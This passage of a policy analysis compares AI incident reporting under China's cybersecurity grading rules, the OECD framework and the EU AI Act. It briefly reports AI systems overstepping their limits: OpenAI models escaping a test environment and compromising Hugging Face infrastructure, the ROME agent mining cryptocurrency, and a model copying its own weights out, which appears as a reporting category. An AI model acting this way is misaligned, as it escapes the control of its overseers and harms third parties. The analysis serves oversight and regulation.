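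Those results were soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 came out little more than six months later with unexpectedly large gains in exploiting flaws. Concordia AI's Risk Index, which tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks across models, shows a similar acceleration. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that, over a year, the highest index so far had risen 31% for cyber offence and 38% for biological risks. In August 2026, AI Safety in China announced that the indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so some of the jump may come from changes in the tests.

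The zones, like TC260's risk levels, describe a model rather than an event. But testers find out on a particular day that a model has crossed a line, and a regulator could start a reporting deadline then, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

The regulator would have to specify the test in detail. GLM-5.3 completed 105 ExploitGym tasks with a two-hour limit per task and 130 with a six-hour limit. If the yellow line were at 120 tasks, a company could stay below it by choosing the shorter limit. It could also use weaker software around the model, or stop testing before the final round of training.

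### Would reporting do more harm than good?

The first worry about grading capabilities early is false alarms. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat. In July 2026, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open-weight model. It didn't achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable proprietary models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. If every strong benchmark score led to a report, the CAC could spend much of its time on models that posed little danger.

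This is a good reason to set a high threshold and to test for the ability that matters, but a weaker reason to require no reports at all. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% a few weeks later, so reassuring results for one model may be a poor guide to the next. A confidential report is also much less disruptive than a public warning. Officials could give the finding a provisional grade, ask another laboratory to repeat the tests, and lower the grade if that laboratory couldn't reproduce the result.

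Independent checks may be too slow, though. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it. CAISI found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of a leading American model from February. If a check of GLM-5.3 had finished 22 days after the model was announced, the result would have come about a week after the planned release of the weights. A company would need to report before setting a release date, or agree to wait for the result.

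Another objection is that companies would test less. If a worrying result starts a four-hour reporting deadline and may delay a product, a manager might prefer not to run the test. The lighter penalties for prompt reporting wouldn't change this much, because a company that never discovers a problem has nothing to report and may expect no penalty. A lighter penalty also wouldn't make up for losing a month's sales.

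The best answer is to require the tests before release, so that skipping them is a violation. Chinese mines must look for major hazards as well as report them, so they can't avoid reporting by refusing to look. Outside testers also help, because a developer that avoids testing can't assume that nobody else will find the problem. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. However, outsiders usually can't test a model until its developer gives them access or releases it, which may be too late.

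Companies also have a reason to publicise their cyber results. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders and compared its scores with those of its rivals. A high score on making nerve agents would have little commercial value, so companies are more likely to avoid or hide chemical and biological tests. A testing requirement would therefore matter most for those capabilities.

The third objection is that the reports could leak. A full account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen could help a terrorist. Many people could see the file if it went through a provincial office to the national CAC, as most companies' serious incident reports do now.

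A first report wouldn't need the dangerous details. The company could describe the type of capability, the test, the score, the safeguards and the planned release date, but leave out the prompts and the model's answers. Specialists could examine those at the company's offices. The 2021 rule on software flaws already restricts publishing vulnerability details before a fix is available, and the Reporting Measures leave incidents involving state secrets to separate procedures. Biological findings could similarly go straight to a small national team.

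Secrecy would offer much less protection once a developer published the model's weights. Anyone with the hardware could then repeat the tests, and the people most interested in the results might be the least likely to report them.

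## Can Chinese incident records be put into a common international format?

Officials could put Chinese incident records into a common international format, but they would lose some information and have to add details the records lack. A Chinese report already contains many of the basic facts required by the best-developed format, the OECD's, such as when an incident happened and how many people it affected. But Chinese operators don't have to explain what an AI system did, and the four Chinese grades don't convert into the OECD's severity terms. China isn't an OECD member, and Chinese bodies are instead leading work on incident guidance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

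### The OECD's severity terms

The OECD's 2024 definitions separate AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly do so. Perset and Aranda also define three more severe terms:

- Serious AI hazard: could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster.
- Serious AI incident: leads to a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
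- AI disaster: a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

The OECD's definitions are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and misinformation can count as a breach of rights. A developer can cause an incident before releasing a model, for example by infringing copyright during training.

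The definitions contain no numbers, and each country may decide what "serious" means. This makes the terms easier for countries with different laws to adopt, but two countries can then describe the same event differently.

### The 29 criteria

In February 2025 the OECD published a reporting format to go with the definitions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its monitor of AI incidents, its portal on product recalls and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that covered other important details. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

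| Dimension | Criteria | Mandatory criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 3 | None |
| Economic context | 4 | None |
| Data and input | 1 | None |
| AI model | 3 | None |
| Task and output | 2 | None |
| Other information | 3 | None |

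The OECD makes the date, the country and the name of the AI system optional because it wants anyone to be able to report an incident, including a bystander who doesn't know which model was involved. A report to a regulator would usually require them.

The most useful criterion for AI is probably how the system relates to the incident. Submitters choose one or more of six links: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. If a bank's AI agent deletes the wrong records, the AI is a direct cause. If a fraudster clones a factory owner's voice, the link is intentional misuse. The ten Chinese categories don't make this distinction.

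The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* sets out a non-binding framework. Perset and colleagues intended it to supplement national reporting rules, and countries can make more of its criteria mandatory.

### Is anyone using it?

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting people submit reports to its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database. In early December 2026, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still described the submission process as under development. The monitor relies on news stories instead. One language model filters out irrelevant events, a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards, and a third adds details such as the severity and type of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups this press coverage into 14 themes.

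By then the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,500 entries, but they are based on news reports labelled by machine, so they are a weak test of a reporting form. For example, an entry dated 1 December 2026 combines cyberattacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and the monitor labels the two together as an incident. The Canadian attacks clearly qualify, but breaking into a simulated network harms nobody, so the test looks more like a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Another entry from the same day covers a breach of Canadian government networks, so the monitor may have counted the same attack twice.

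No Chinese body appears to have adopted the framework or commented on it publicly. The long list of contributors in Perset and colleagues' paper includes nobody from a Chinese institution. China isn't an OECD member, but that doesn't fully explain this, because the list includes people from India and from Singapore's media regulator, and neither country is a member.

The OECD's monitor still records Chinese incidents from press coverage, as it did with police penalties for AI-generated rumours in Gansu and Henan. It therefore misses incidents that companies report confidentially to the CAC, unless journalists also cover them.

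### What a Chinese report would keep and lose

Suppose the CAC decided to share its AI-related reports in the OECD format. The table matches the contents of a Chinese report, as translated by China Law Library, with the closest OECD criteria.

| Chinese report | Closest OECD criteria | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and affected system | Organisation that developed or deployed the AI; name and version of the AI system | Partly carries over, since the damaged system may not be the AI system |
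| Time and place | Date of first known occurrence; country | Carries over, but the hour and province move to the description |
| Type of incident | Description | The category survives only as free text |
| Grade | Severity | Needs a new judgement |
| Impact and scale | Type of harm; quantification of harm; affected stakeholders; critical infrastructure | Money lost and people affected carry over, but hours of outage have no set field |
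| Measures taken and their effect | Actions taken | Carries over |
| Ransom amount, payment method and date | Economic losses, if the victim paid | Mostly lost |
| Likely further harm | Additional information | The forecast survives only as free text |
| Preliminary cause | How the AI system relates to the incident; links to the model or its training data | Carries over only if the report mentions AI |
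| Clues about attackers, methods and vulnerabilities | None | Lost, unless someone adds them as free text |
| Planned next steps | Actions taken | Partly carries over |
| Requests for help | None | Lost |
| Protection of the scene | None | Lost |

(China Law Library translates the last item as "environmental protection at the incident site". It almost certainly means preserving evidence, for example by not wiping a hacked server, and has nothing to do with pollution.)

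Some of these losses don't matter. The provincial CAC needs to see a hospital's request for emergency help immediately, but the request is of little use to a researcher in Paris reading the record six months later.

The information missing from the Chinese report is a bigger problem. An official could fill in the OECD's mandatory title, description and submitter from the report, but would have to think about the severity and type of harm. Supporting material could be hard to provide because the best evidence may be confidential, though Perset and colleagues say that sharing should respect privacy, intellectual property and security laws.

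The last mandatory item, the AI system's link to the incident, may be impossible to complete because the Reporting Measures don't require operators to mention AI. For example, if an AI agent at an online shop misread an instruction and deleted the order history of two million customers, the shop could truthfully report "data loss caused by an operating error" and comply with the rule. An official reading that report would have no reason to send it to the OECD.

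Many of the optional criteria have no Chinese counterpart either. They cover the model's version, its task, how widely the organisation had deployed it, whether several AI systems interacted and how much the system could do without human approval. These details could reveal, for example, that ten unrelated companies had trouble with the same version of an agent.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* why such gaps are hard to repair later. They tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and found that the rules depended on agreed definitions, which depended on what data somebody had collected. If nobody records the AI's role, even a well-designed threshold can't include it.

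The operator's final review would be easier to convert than the first report, because by then the operator should know the cause. For instance, the engineers who trained the ROME agent at first treated its cryptocurrency mining as an ordinary security problem, so an early OECD report would have left out the AI's role. Adding a line to the final review with the OECD's six links as options would close the most important gap.

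### Where would the attack clues go?

The OECD format is weakest on security information, where the Chinese report is strongest. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the framework lacks information that security teams need, such as a classification of the vulnerability. These teams also want to know how many attackers are aware of a flaw, because they can warn everyone about a widely known flaw but may prefer to keep quiet about a little-known one until engineers have fixed it.

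The article suggests either leaving security incidents out of the common format or adding a security extension. It also warns against requiring detailed attack records when a robot injures someone or an algorithm violates people's rights. The Chinese report has a milder version of this problem. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice would have nowhere to record what the chatbot told its users, although the report has a place for clues about the attacker.

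ETSI, a European standards body, is working on an extension. The ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) specification has three planned parts, because its drafters found that people working on AI safety and AI security needed different information:

1. a framework that helps organisations find each other's incident databases and formats
2. a common record with the OECD's structure
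3. a security record

A Chinese report would probably fit the second and third parts together better than the OECD form alone. The number of people harmed could go in the common record, and clues about the attacker could go in the security record. ETSI designed the first part for many different formats, so a Chinese database could in principle be listed there without changing its own records.

### Why the grades don't convert

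The examples below show why matching the scales by rank fails. Under that mapping, a particularly major incident would become a disaster, a major incident would become a serious incident, and the lower two grades would become ordinary incidents.

| Event | Chinese grade | OECD term |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies 12 million chatbot users' personal information without touching the model | Major | Possibly not an AI incident |
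| An AI tool's mistake takes a critical payment network completely offline for seven hours, with no lasting damage | Particularly major | Probably an incident |
| A chatbot's wrong advice leads to one patient's death | None or general, unless officials use a general clause | Serious incident |
| Testers find that an unreleased model can help a novice make a nerve agent | Probably none | Serious hazard |

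The payment network outage gets China's highest grade because critical infrastructure stopped for more than six hours. The OECD counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as serious only if it is irreversible, and this one wasn't. The outage could still be a serious incident if it did serious harm in another way, for example by bankrupting thousands of small shops.

The patient's death has the opposite result because one death is enough to make an AI incident serious, but the CAC's numerical thresholds don't cover deaths. An event with a low Chinese grade can therefore rank as a more serious AI incident than an event with the highest grade, so no table could convert the grades reliably.

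The theft of user records is hard to classify as an AI incident, because the development, use or malfunction of an AI system doesn't seem to have led to it. The victim is an AI company, but an intruder could steal the same kind of data from a business that has nothing to do with AI. If the chatbot itself had revealed other users' conversations, the leak would clearly be an AI incident, but its Chinese grade would be the same as the theft's.

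The scales also group events differently. According to Perset and Aranda, several smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, and the words "series of events" in the OECD definition allow for this. If chatbots at 30 companies gave wrong refund advice, China might count 30 general incidents, while the OECD could treat them as one series, but only if somebody had first collected the 30 records.

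A more detailed severity scale wouldn't necessarily solve this. Gomez and colleagues applied a five-level scale to ten cases, including the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which reached about 6,700 images an hour. In that case and one on psychological harm from chatbots, the harm reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators clearly considered it severe. The scale had no way to combine harm across categories, and China's thresholds have the same weakness.

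Scales that do use numbers can also set very different thresholds. Gomez and colleagues note that one threshold in California's law on advanced AI models is more than $1 billion in property damage. China's highest grade starts at a direct loss of 100 million yuan, or roughly $14 million.

The practical solution is to record both the Chinese grade and an OECD severity term. An official could enter the Chinese grade under the "other" option in the OECD's severity field, which has space for an explanation, and choose the OECD term separately, based on the facts. A reader could then see that China had graded the payment outage as particularly major without mistaking it for a disaster.

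### China's own route through the ITU

China is a full member of the ITU, which writes technical standards for telecommunications. On 19 November 2025, China's industry ministry, the state-owned China Information Communication Technologies Group, the phone maker Vivo and South Korea's Soonchunhyang University submitted the *Proposal to initiate a new work item X.sim-gai* (2025) to the ITU. They asked its security study group to write guidelines on managing security incidents in generative AI services.

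The study group quickly registered the project, on 11 December. According to the ITU's *Guidelines for security incident management of generative artificial intelligence services* (2025), the guidelines should help providers prepare for, detect, respond to and learn from incidents, and make organisations' responses more consistent. The project's supporters are China Unicom, China Mobile, Alibaba, Ant Group and the Korean university, the only supporter from outside China. The planned completion date is December 2027.

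The industry ministry and its partners submitted the ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) on 24 August 2026, for a meeting in September. The project was previously called X.sim-gAI. The CAC and TC260, which wrote China's domestic rules and guidance on the subject, are not among the named sponsors of any of these documents.

Only people with an ITU account can read the drafts, so others can't yet tell whether the guidelines will include severity grades or a reporting form, or borrow from TC260's Generative AI Response Guide. The stages in the public summary don't help, because almost every incident management guide has similar ones.

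The project may not produce a common format. Its summary is about how organisations handle incidents and doesn't mention a shared record. Two companies could follow the same steps for containing a faulty chatbot and still write reports that are hard to compare. The project's scope is also narrower than the OECD's. A driverless car that hits a cyclist, or a lending model that rejects women's applications, could be an AI incident for the OECD but is unlikely to be a security incident in a generative AI service.

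ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own rules. Even so, Chinese companies may find an ITU standard that they helped write easier to adopt than an OECD framework that China had no part in. A Chinese provider with customers in Indonesia and Brazil could use one set of procedures in all three countries.

The two efforts could still be made compatible. The ITU project is formally linked to the joint security committee of ISO and the IEC, two other global standards bodies. According to the article on the OECD's policy site, ISO is also considering a standard based on the OECD framework. If that standard included a security record, and the ITU guidelines referred to it, Chinese companies could follow the ITU's procedures and still produce reports in a format that other countries could read.

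## Would the same event be reportable in China and in the European Union?

The same event would sometimes be reportable in both places, though often for different reasons. Of the four invented events compared below, a large data leak and a power cut would need reports in both. A patient's death caused by an AI error would need one in the EU, but probably not under China's cybersecurity rules. A test that reveals a dangerous capability wouldn't be a reportable incident in the EU and probably wouldn't be one in China. As of December 2026, most of the EU reports would be due under older laws on medical devices, personal data and network security, because the EU has postponed much of its AI Act.

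China and the EU are still natural places to compare. In July 2025 they were the only two jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has no severity grades. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

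- (a) death, or serious damage to someone's health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses a fatal treatment, the error can count as a serious incident even though the doctor made the final decision. Point (c) is also broad, because it doesn't require the infringement to be serious. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her sex could in principle cause a serious incident.

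DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised this.

### The duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, usually the companies that develop them and sell them under their own names. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and helping to run critical infrastructure. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

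The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Incident | Latest deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (broadly, illegal conduct that harms people in several EU countries) | 2 days |
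| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider usually has to report sooner, as soon as it establishes that the AI probably caused the incident. If someone died, it has to report as soon as it suspects that the AI was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first.

The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a faulty model overnight to see what went wrong could break this rule. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident.

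Article 73 also avoids some double reporting. If the AI is a medical device or part of one, or if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

The European Commission was due to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The first aim listed in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that helps authorities notice harmful patterns. Under the draft, an organisation using an AI system takes over the provider's duty to report if the provider doesn't reply within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

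### Does Article 73 apply yet?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

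Article 73 is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the EU postponed only Chapter III. On paper, the reporting duty has therefore applied for four months.

The EU reporting duty probably covers almost nothing in practice yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2027 or 2028. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules start, which includes every such system on sale today, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A company could still report a serious incident voluntarily, but a regulator would struggle to punish it for not reporting.

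The exemption could last for years. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system before December 2027, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, its reports will usually go to the Commission's AI Office, which will pass the information to a national authority. The exceptions are AI in regulated products and systems that run critical infrastructure.

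### The duty for the most powerful models

A separate reporting duty already applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. National Law Review notes that the Omnibus didn't delay the reporting duties for these models.

Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

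The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign its safety and security chapter.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
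| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with Article 55.

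The row on cybersecurity breaches isn't in Article 3(49), and it brings the Code closest to the Chinese idea of an incident. It would apply if an intruder had copied a model's weights but not yet used them.

Events in 2026 showed that the EU rule is still uncertain. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but future ones may not be. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must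 be to be reportable.

In October the AI Office requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these events. One likely reason is Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing on a model before its release. An escape from a laboratory test could fall under that exclusion, however much damage it did outside the laboratory.

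### Kind of harm or size of harm

Reporting under EU rules depends mainly on whether a listed harm occurred, while reporting under Chinese rules depends mainly on how large the harm was. The two systems also differ on who reports and what sets the deadline.

| | EU AI Act | China's Reporting Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An AI system led to a listed harm | The incident is graded relatively major or above |
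| Who reports | Mainly the company that made the AI | The operator of the affected network |
| What sets the deadline | The kind of harm | The kind of operator |
| Longest deadline for a first report | 15 days for high-risk systems | 4 hours |
| Role of AI | AI must have caused the harm, at least indirectly | Makes no difference |

The longest EU deadline is 90 times the longest Chinese one, partly because of the need to show causation. A Chinese operator can report that its service is down before it knows why, while an EU provider has to work out whether its AI was responsible and may need a hospital's records to do so.

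The Chinese test is easier to apply in borderline cases because it uses numbers. A cybersecurity incident with direct losses of 5 million yuan is reportable in China, but an EU company has to judge whether the same loss is "serious harm to property". The EU test is much clearer when an incident causes a death.

### Four events under both systems

Suppose the following events happen in a Chinese city and, separately, in an EU country:

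1. A hospital's AI system, sold as a medical device, misreads a scan, and one patient dies after the wrong treatment.
2. An intruder copies 1.2 million people's records from a private company's chatbot service.
3. An AI controller shuts down an electricity company's entire control system for three hours. The system is designated critical infrastructure, and 800,000 people lose power. Nothing is permanently damaged.
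4. A company's testers find that its unreleased model can help a novice make a nerve agent.

The table gives the position in December 2026. The Chinese columns apply the Reporting Measures, as Morgan Lewis translates them.

| Event | Chinese grade | Chinese deadline and recipient | EU status | EU deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's death | None or general, unless officials use a general clause | None | Reportable under medical-device law | 10 days, to the national medical-device authority |
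| Chatbot leak | Relatively major | 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | Reportable under data protection law | 72 hours, to the data protection authority |
| Power cut | Major | 1 hour, to the department that oversees the infrastructure's protection and the police | Reportable under network security law | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 for a fuller report, to the national cybersecurity authority or response team |
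| Dangerous capability | Probably none | None | Not a serious incident | None |

The patient's death meets the AI Act's definition, but a single death meets none of China's numerical thresholds. In the EU, the death is reportable under the medical device rules rather than the AI Act, because the Act's exception for medical devices leaves deaths to those rules and will still do so after August 2028. China's separate device rules require the manufacturer to report a suspected death within seven days. Health regulators in both places would therefore be told of the death, but the CAC might not.

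The result would be different if the patient had asked an ordinary chatbot for advice. Device rules might not apply in either China or the EU. If the chatbot used a model with systemic risk, the model's provider would already have to report the death to the EU's AI Office, within ten days if it had signed the Code. In China, the death might go unreported.

The chatbot leak is quick to assess under both systems because both have conventional rules on leaks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no minimum number of victims and requires a report unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. If the intruder had copied 300 people's conversations about their mental health, the company would have to report the leak in the EU. In China, the number of people alone would make it a general incident.

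An ordinary customer-service chatbot isn't high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't apply to the leak even after 2027. If the company also made the underlying model and the model had systemic risk, it might have to report the leak to the AI Office too. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* warns that AI Act reports don't replace GDPR reports.

**The power cut.** The three-hour stoppage makes this a major incident in China. The 800,000 people affected would only have made it relatively major.

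Under the AI Act, the same outage might not be a serious incident, because the electricity came back and nothing was permanently damaged. The EU report is instead due under NIS2, a directive on the security of important networks. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that in sectors NIS2 already covers, the Commission plans to apply the Act's Article 73 only to violations of fundamental rights.

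Article 73's exception depends on whether the AI *provider* has equivalent reporting duties, and a small software firm that sold the controller to the electricity company might have none. Once the high-risk rules apply, that firm could have two days to decide whether the outage was irreversible, whereas in China the electricity company would report it.

Shorter outages, by contrast, can be reportable in China but not in the EU. If critical infrastructure in China stops completely for 12 minutes, the operator must report it within an hour. Under NIS2, an EU operator must report only "significant" incidents, and a 12-minute outage without lasting damage may not qualify.

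**The dangerous capability** hasn't harmed anyone, so the finding doesn't meet Article 3(49). The AI Office might still learn about it from a company's report on the model. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, and companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each such model, including test results. They normally send it by the time they release the model, so the timing depends on the release date, not on when the testers found the danger. A company that never released the model in the EU might never send a report.

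Neither China nor the European Union has an incident rule for this case, but China is stricter about ordinary software flaws because its 2021 rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a duty, in force since 11 September 2026, to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Neither rule would cover a model's skill at designing a nerve agent.

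### What a company in both places must do

Morgan Lewis notes that the Chinese Measures cover foreign companies that operate networks or provide online services in China. A French company with a chatbot in Shanghai therefore has the same four-hour reporting deadline as its Chinese competitors. The AI Act likewise applies to Chinese companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU.

If a faulty update harms users in both Shanghai and Paris, the company should work to the Chinese deadline first. In the first few hours, it needs to count affected people, estimate losses and record how long any service was down. For the EU rules, it should also record whether anyone died or was hurt, whether the AI caused the harm, and which version of the model was running. Before engineers fix the model, they should save a copy of the faulty version and check whether they need to inform an EU authority first.

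The company also needs to decide which part of the business owes each report. The French parent that developed the model may owe the EU report, while the Shanghai subsidiary that runs the service owes the Chinese one. Early reports to the Chinese authorities will contain guesses, so staff should record what they knew at each stage in case an EU report ten days later gives different figures.

Article 73 also sends reports to the country where the incident occurred, so a death in Shanghai would not by itself require a report. Article 55 has no explicit limit of this kind. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents affected the EU, but that doesn't settle whether a company must report an incident with no effect there.

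China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company should find out whether this covers a request from the EU's AI Office before it hands over logs stored in Shanghai.

### What would make the two systems compatible?

Matching the deadlines would do little to make the same events reportable in both places. If China allowed ten days to report, the patient's death would still fall below its numerical thresholds. Adding Chinese-style grades to the AI Act wouldn't help much either, because the EU would still require a listed harm for a "major" incident, while China would still require damage to a network, system or data.

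It would be more useful for both places to collect the same basic facts. If every report gave the number of deaths and injuries, the number of people whose data leaked, the direct losses, the length of any outage and the AI's role, officials in either place could apply their own test to a case from the other. The Commission is already trying to align its reporting template with the OECD framework. China could add similar fields to its own form without adopting the AI Act's definition.

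Two larger changes would remove some of the mismatches. China could require a report for any incident that causes a death or serious injury, and the Commission could give figures for when an outage or financial loss is "serious". The EU would still need to decide how to treat large but reversible disruptions, such as the three-hour power cut.

The EU is also considering a single portal for reports under several of its digital laws, as part of a wider package that would amend the GDPR and NIS2. After the AI changes took effect, White & Case wrote that the rest of the package was still under negotiation. A portal would save companies from filing the same facts several times in Europe, but they would still have to file any report required in China separately.

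Under the existing incident rules, reports under Article 73 go to European authorities, and reports under the Reporting Measures go to Chinese ones. If a hospital in Lyon discovered that a version of an AI model misread scans, regulators in Shanghai would probably have to learn about it from the company or the press.

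## Should China extend the cybersecurity standard or write a separate one for AI?

China should probably do both, starting with an AI annex to the cybersecurity standard, GB/T 20986-2023. An annex would let companies record an AI system's role in an incident without learning a new scheme. But it would miss most deepfake frauds, dangerous answers and discoveries of dangerous capabilities, because the standard's definition of an incident requires harm to a network, system, data or business application. Those events need a separate AI standard, which could keep the same four grades. Companies wouldn't have to follow either document until the CAC added it to its reporting rules.

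### Four designs

TC260 could leave the standard unchanged and let companies file unusual AI events under its catch-all category, "other". It could also add an AI annex to the standard, or keep issuing guides for particular services, as it did with the Generative AI Response Guide. Or it could write a separate AI incident standard that uses the same four grades.

| Design | Speed | Legal force | Coverage | Burden on firms |
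|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use "other" | Immediate | Binding now, for events that meet the definition | Some behavioural failures and misuse, no capability discoveries | Lowest |
| AI annex | About a year | Voluntary until the CAC updates its Grading Guide | Mostly the same events, but with better records | Low, a few more questions on a form |
| More guides | About nine months each | Voluntary | Varies by service, with gaps between guides | Grows with each guide |
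| Separate AI standard | One to two years | Voluntary until the CAC adopts it | Could cover all three kinds of AI event | Highest, with new definitions and thresholds |

These times are rough estimates based on recent projects. The Generative AI Response Guide took nine months to go from draft to final version, and the national standard on generative AI services took 14 months to develop from a technical document. Standards on new subjects can take longer. TC260 took almost ten months to publish even a draft of its standard on grading AI applications. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that a mandatory standard for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, should be approved in April 2027, 16 months after the CAC published draft rules for them.

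Classifying an incident as "other" is easy, but it gives officials almost no information. If 40 companies report under "other" that the same agent deleted their files, the CAC's statistics will show 40 unexplained events.

An annex could fix this by adding a few questions about cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes schemes that classify incidents by cause from schemes that classify them by harm. One causal scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, classifies events by who or what caused them, whether they were intentional, and when they happened. A Chinese reporting form that recorded these three factors could keep the ten existing categories and still separate the three kinds of AI event.

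| Event | Cause | Intentional? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's agent deletes the wrong records | AI system | No | After release |
| A fraudster clones a factory owner's voice | Person | Yes | After release |
| Testers find that a model can help make a nerve agent | None yet, since nobody has done harm | Not applicable | Before release |

The annex couldn't easily change the definition of an incident, though. If TC260 dropped the harm requirement, every damaging online rumour and telephone scam could become a cybersecurity incident, whether or not it involved AI.

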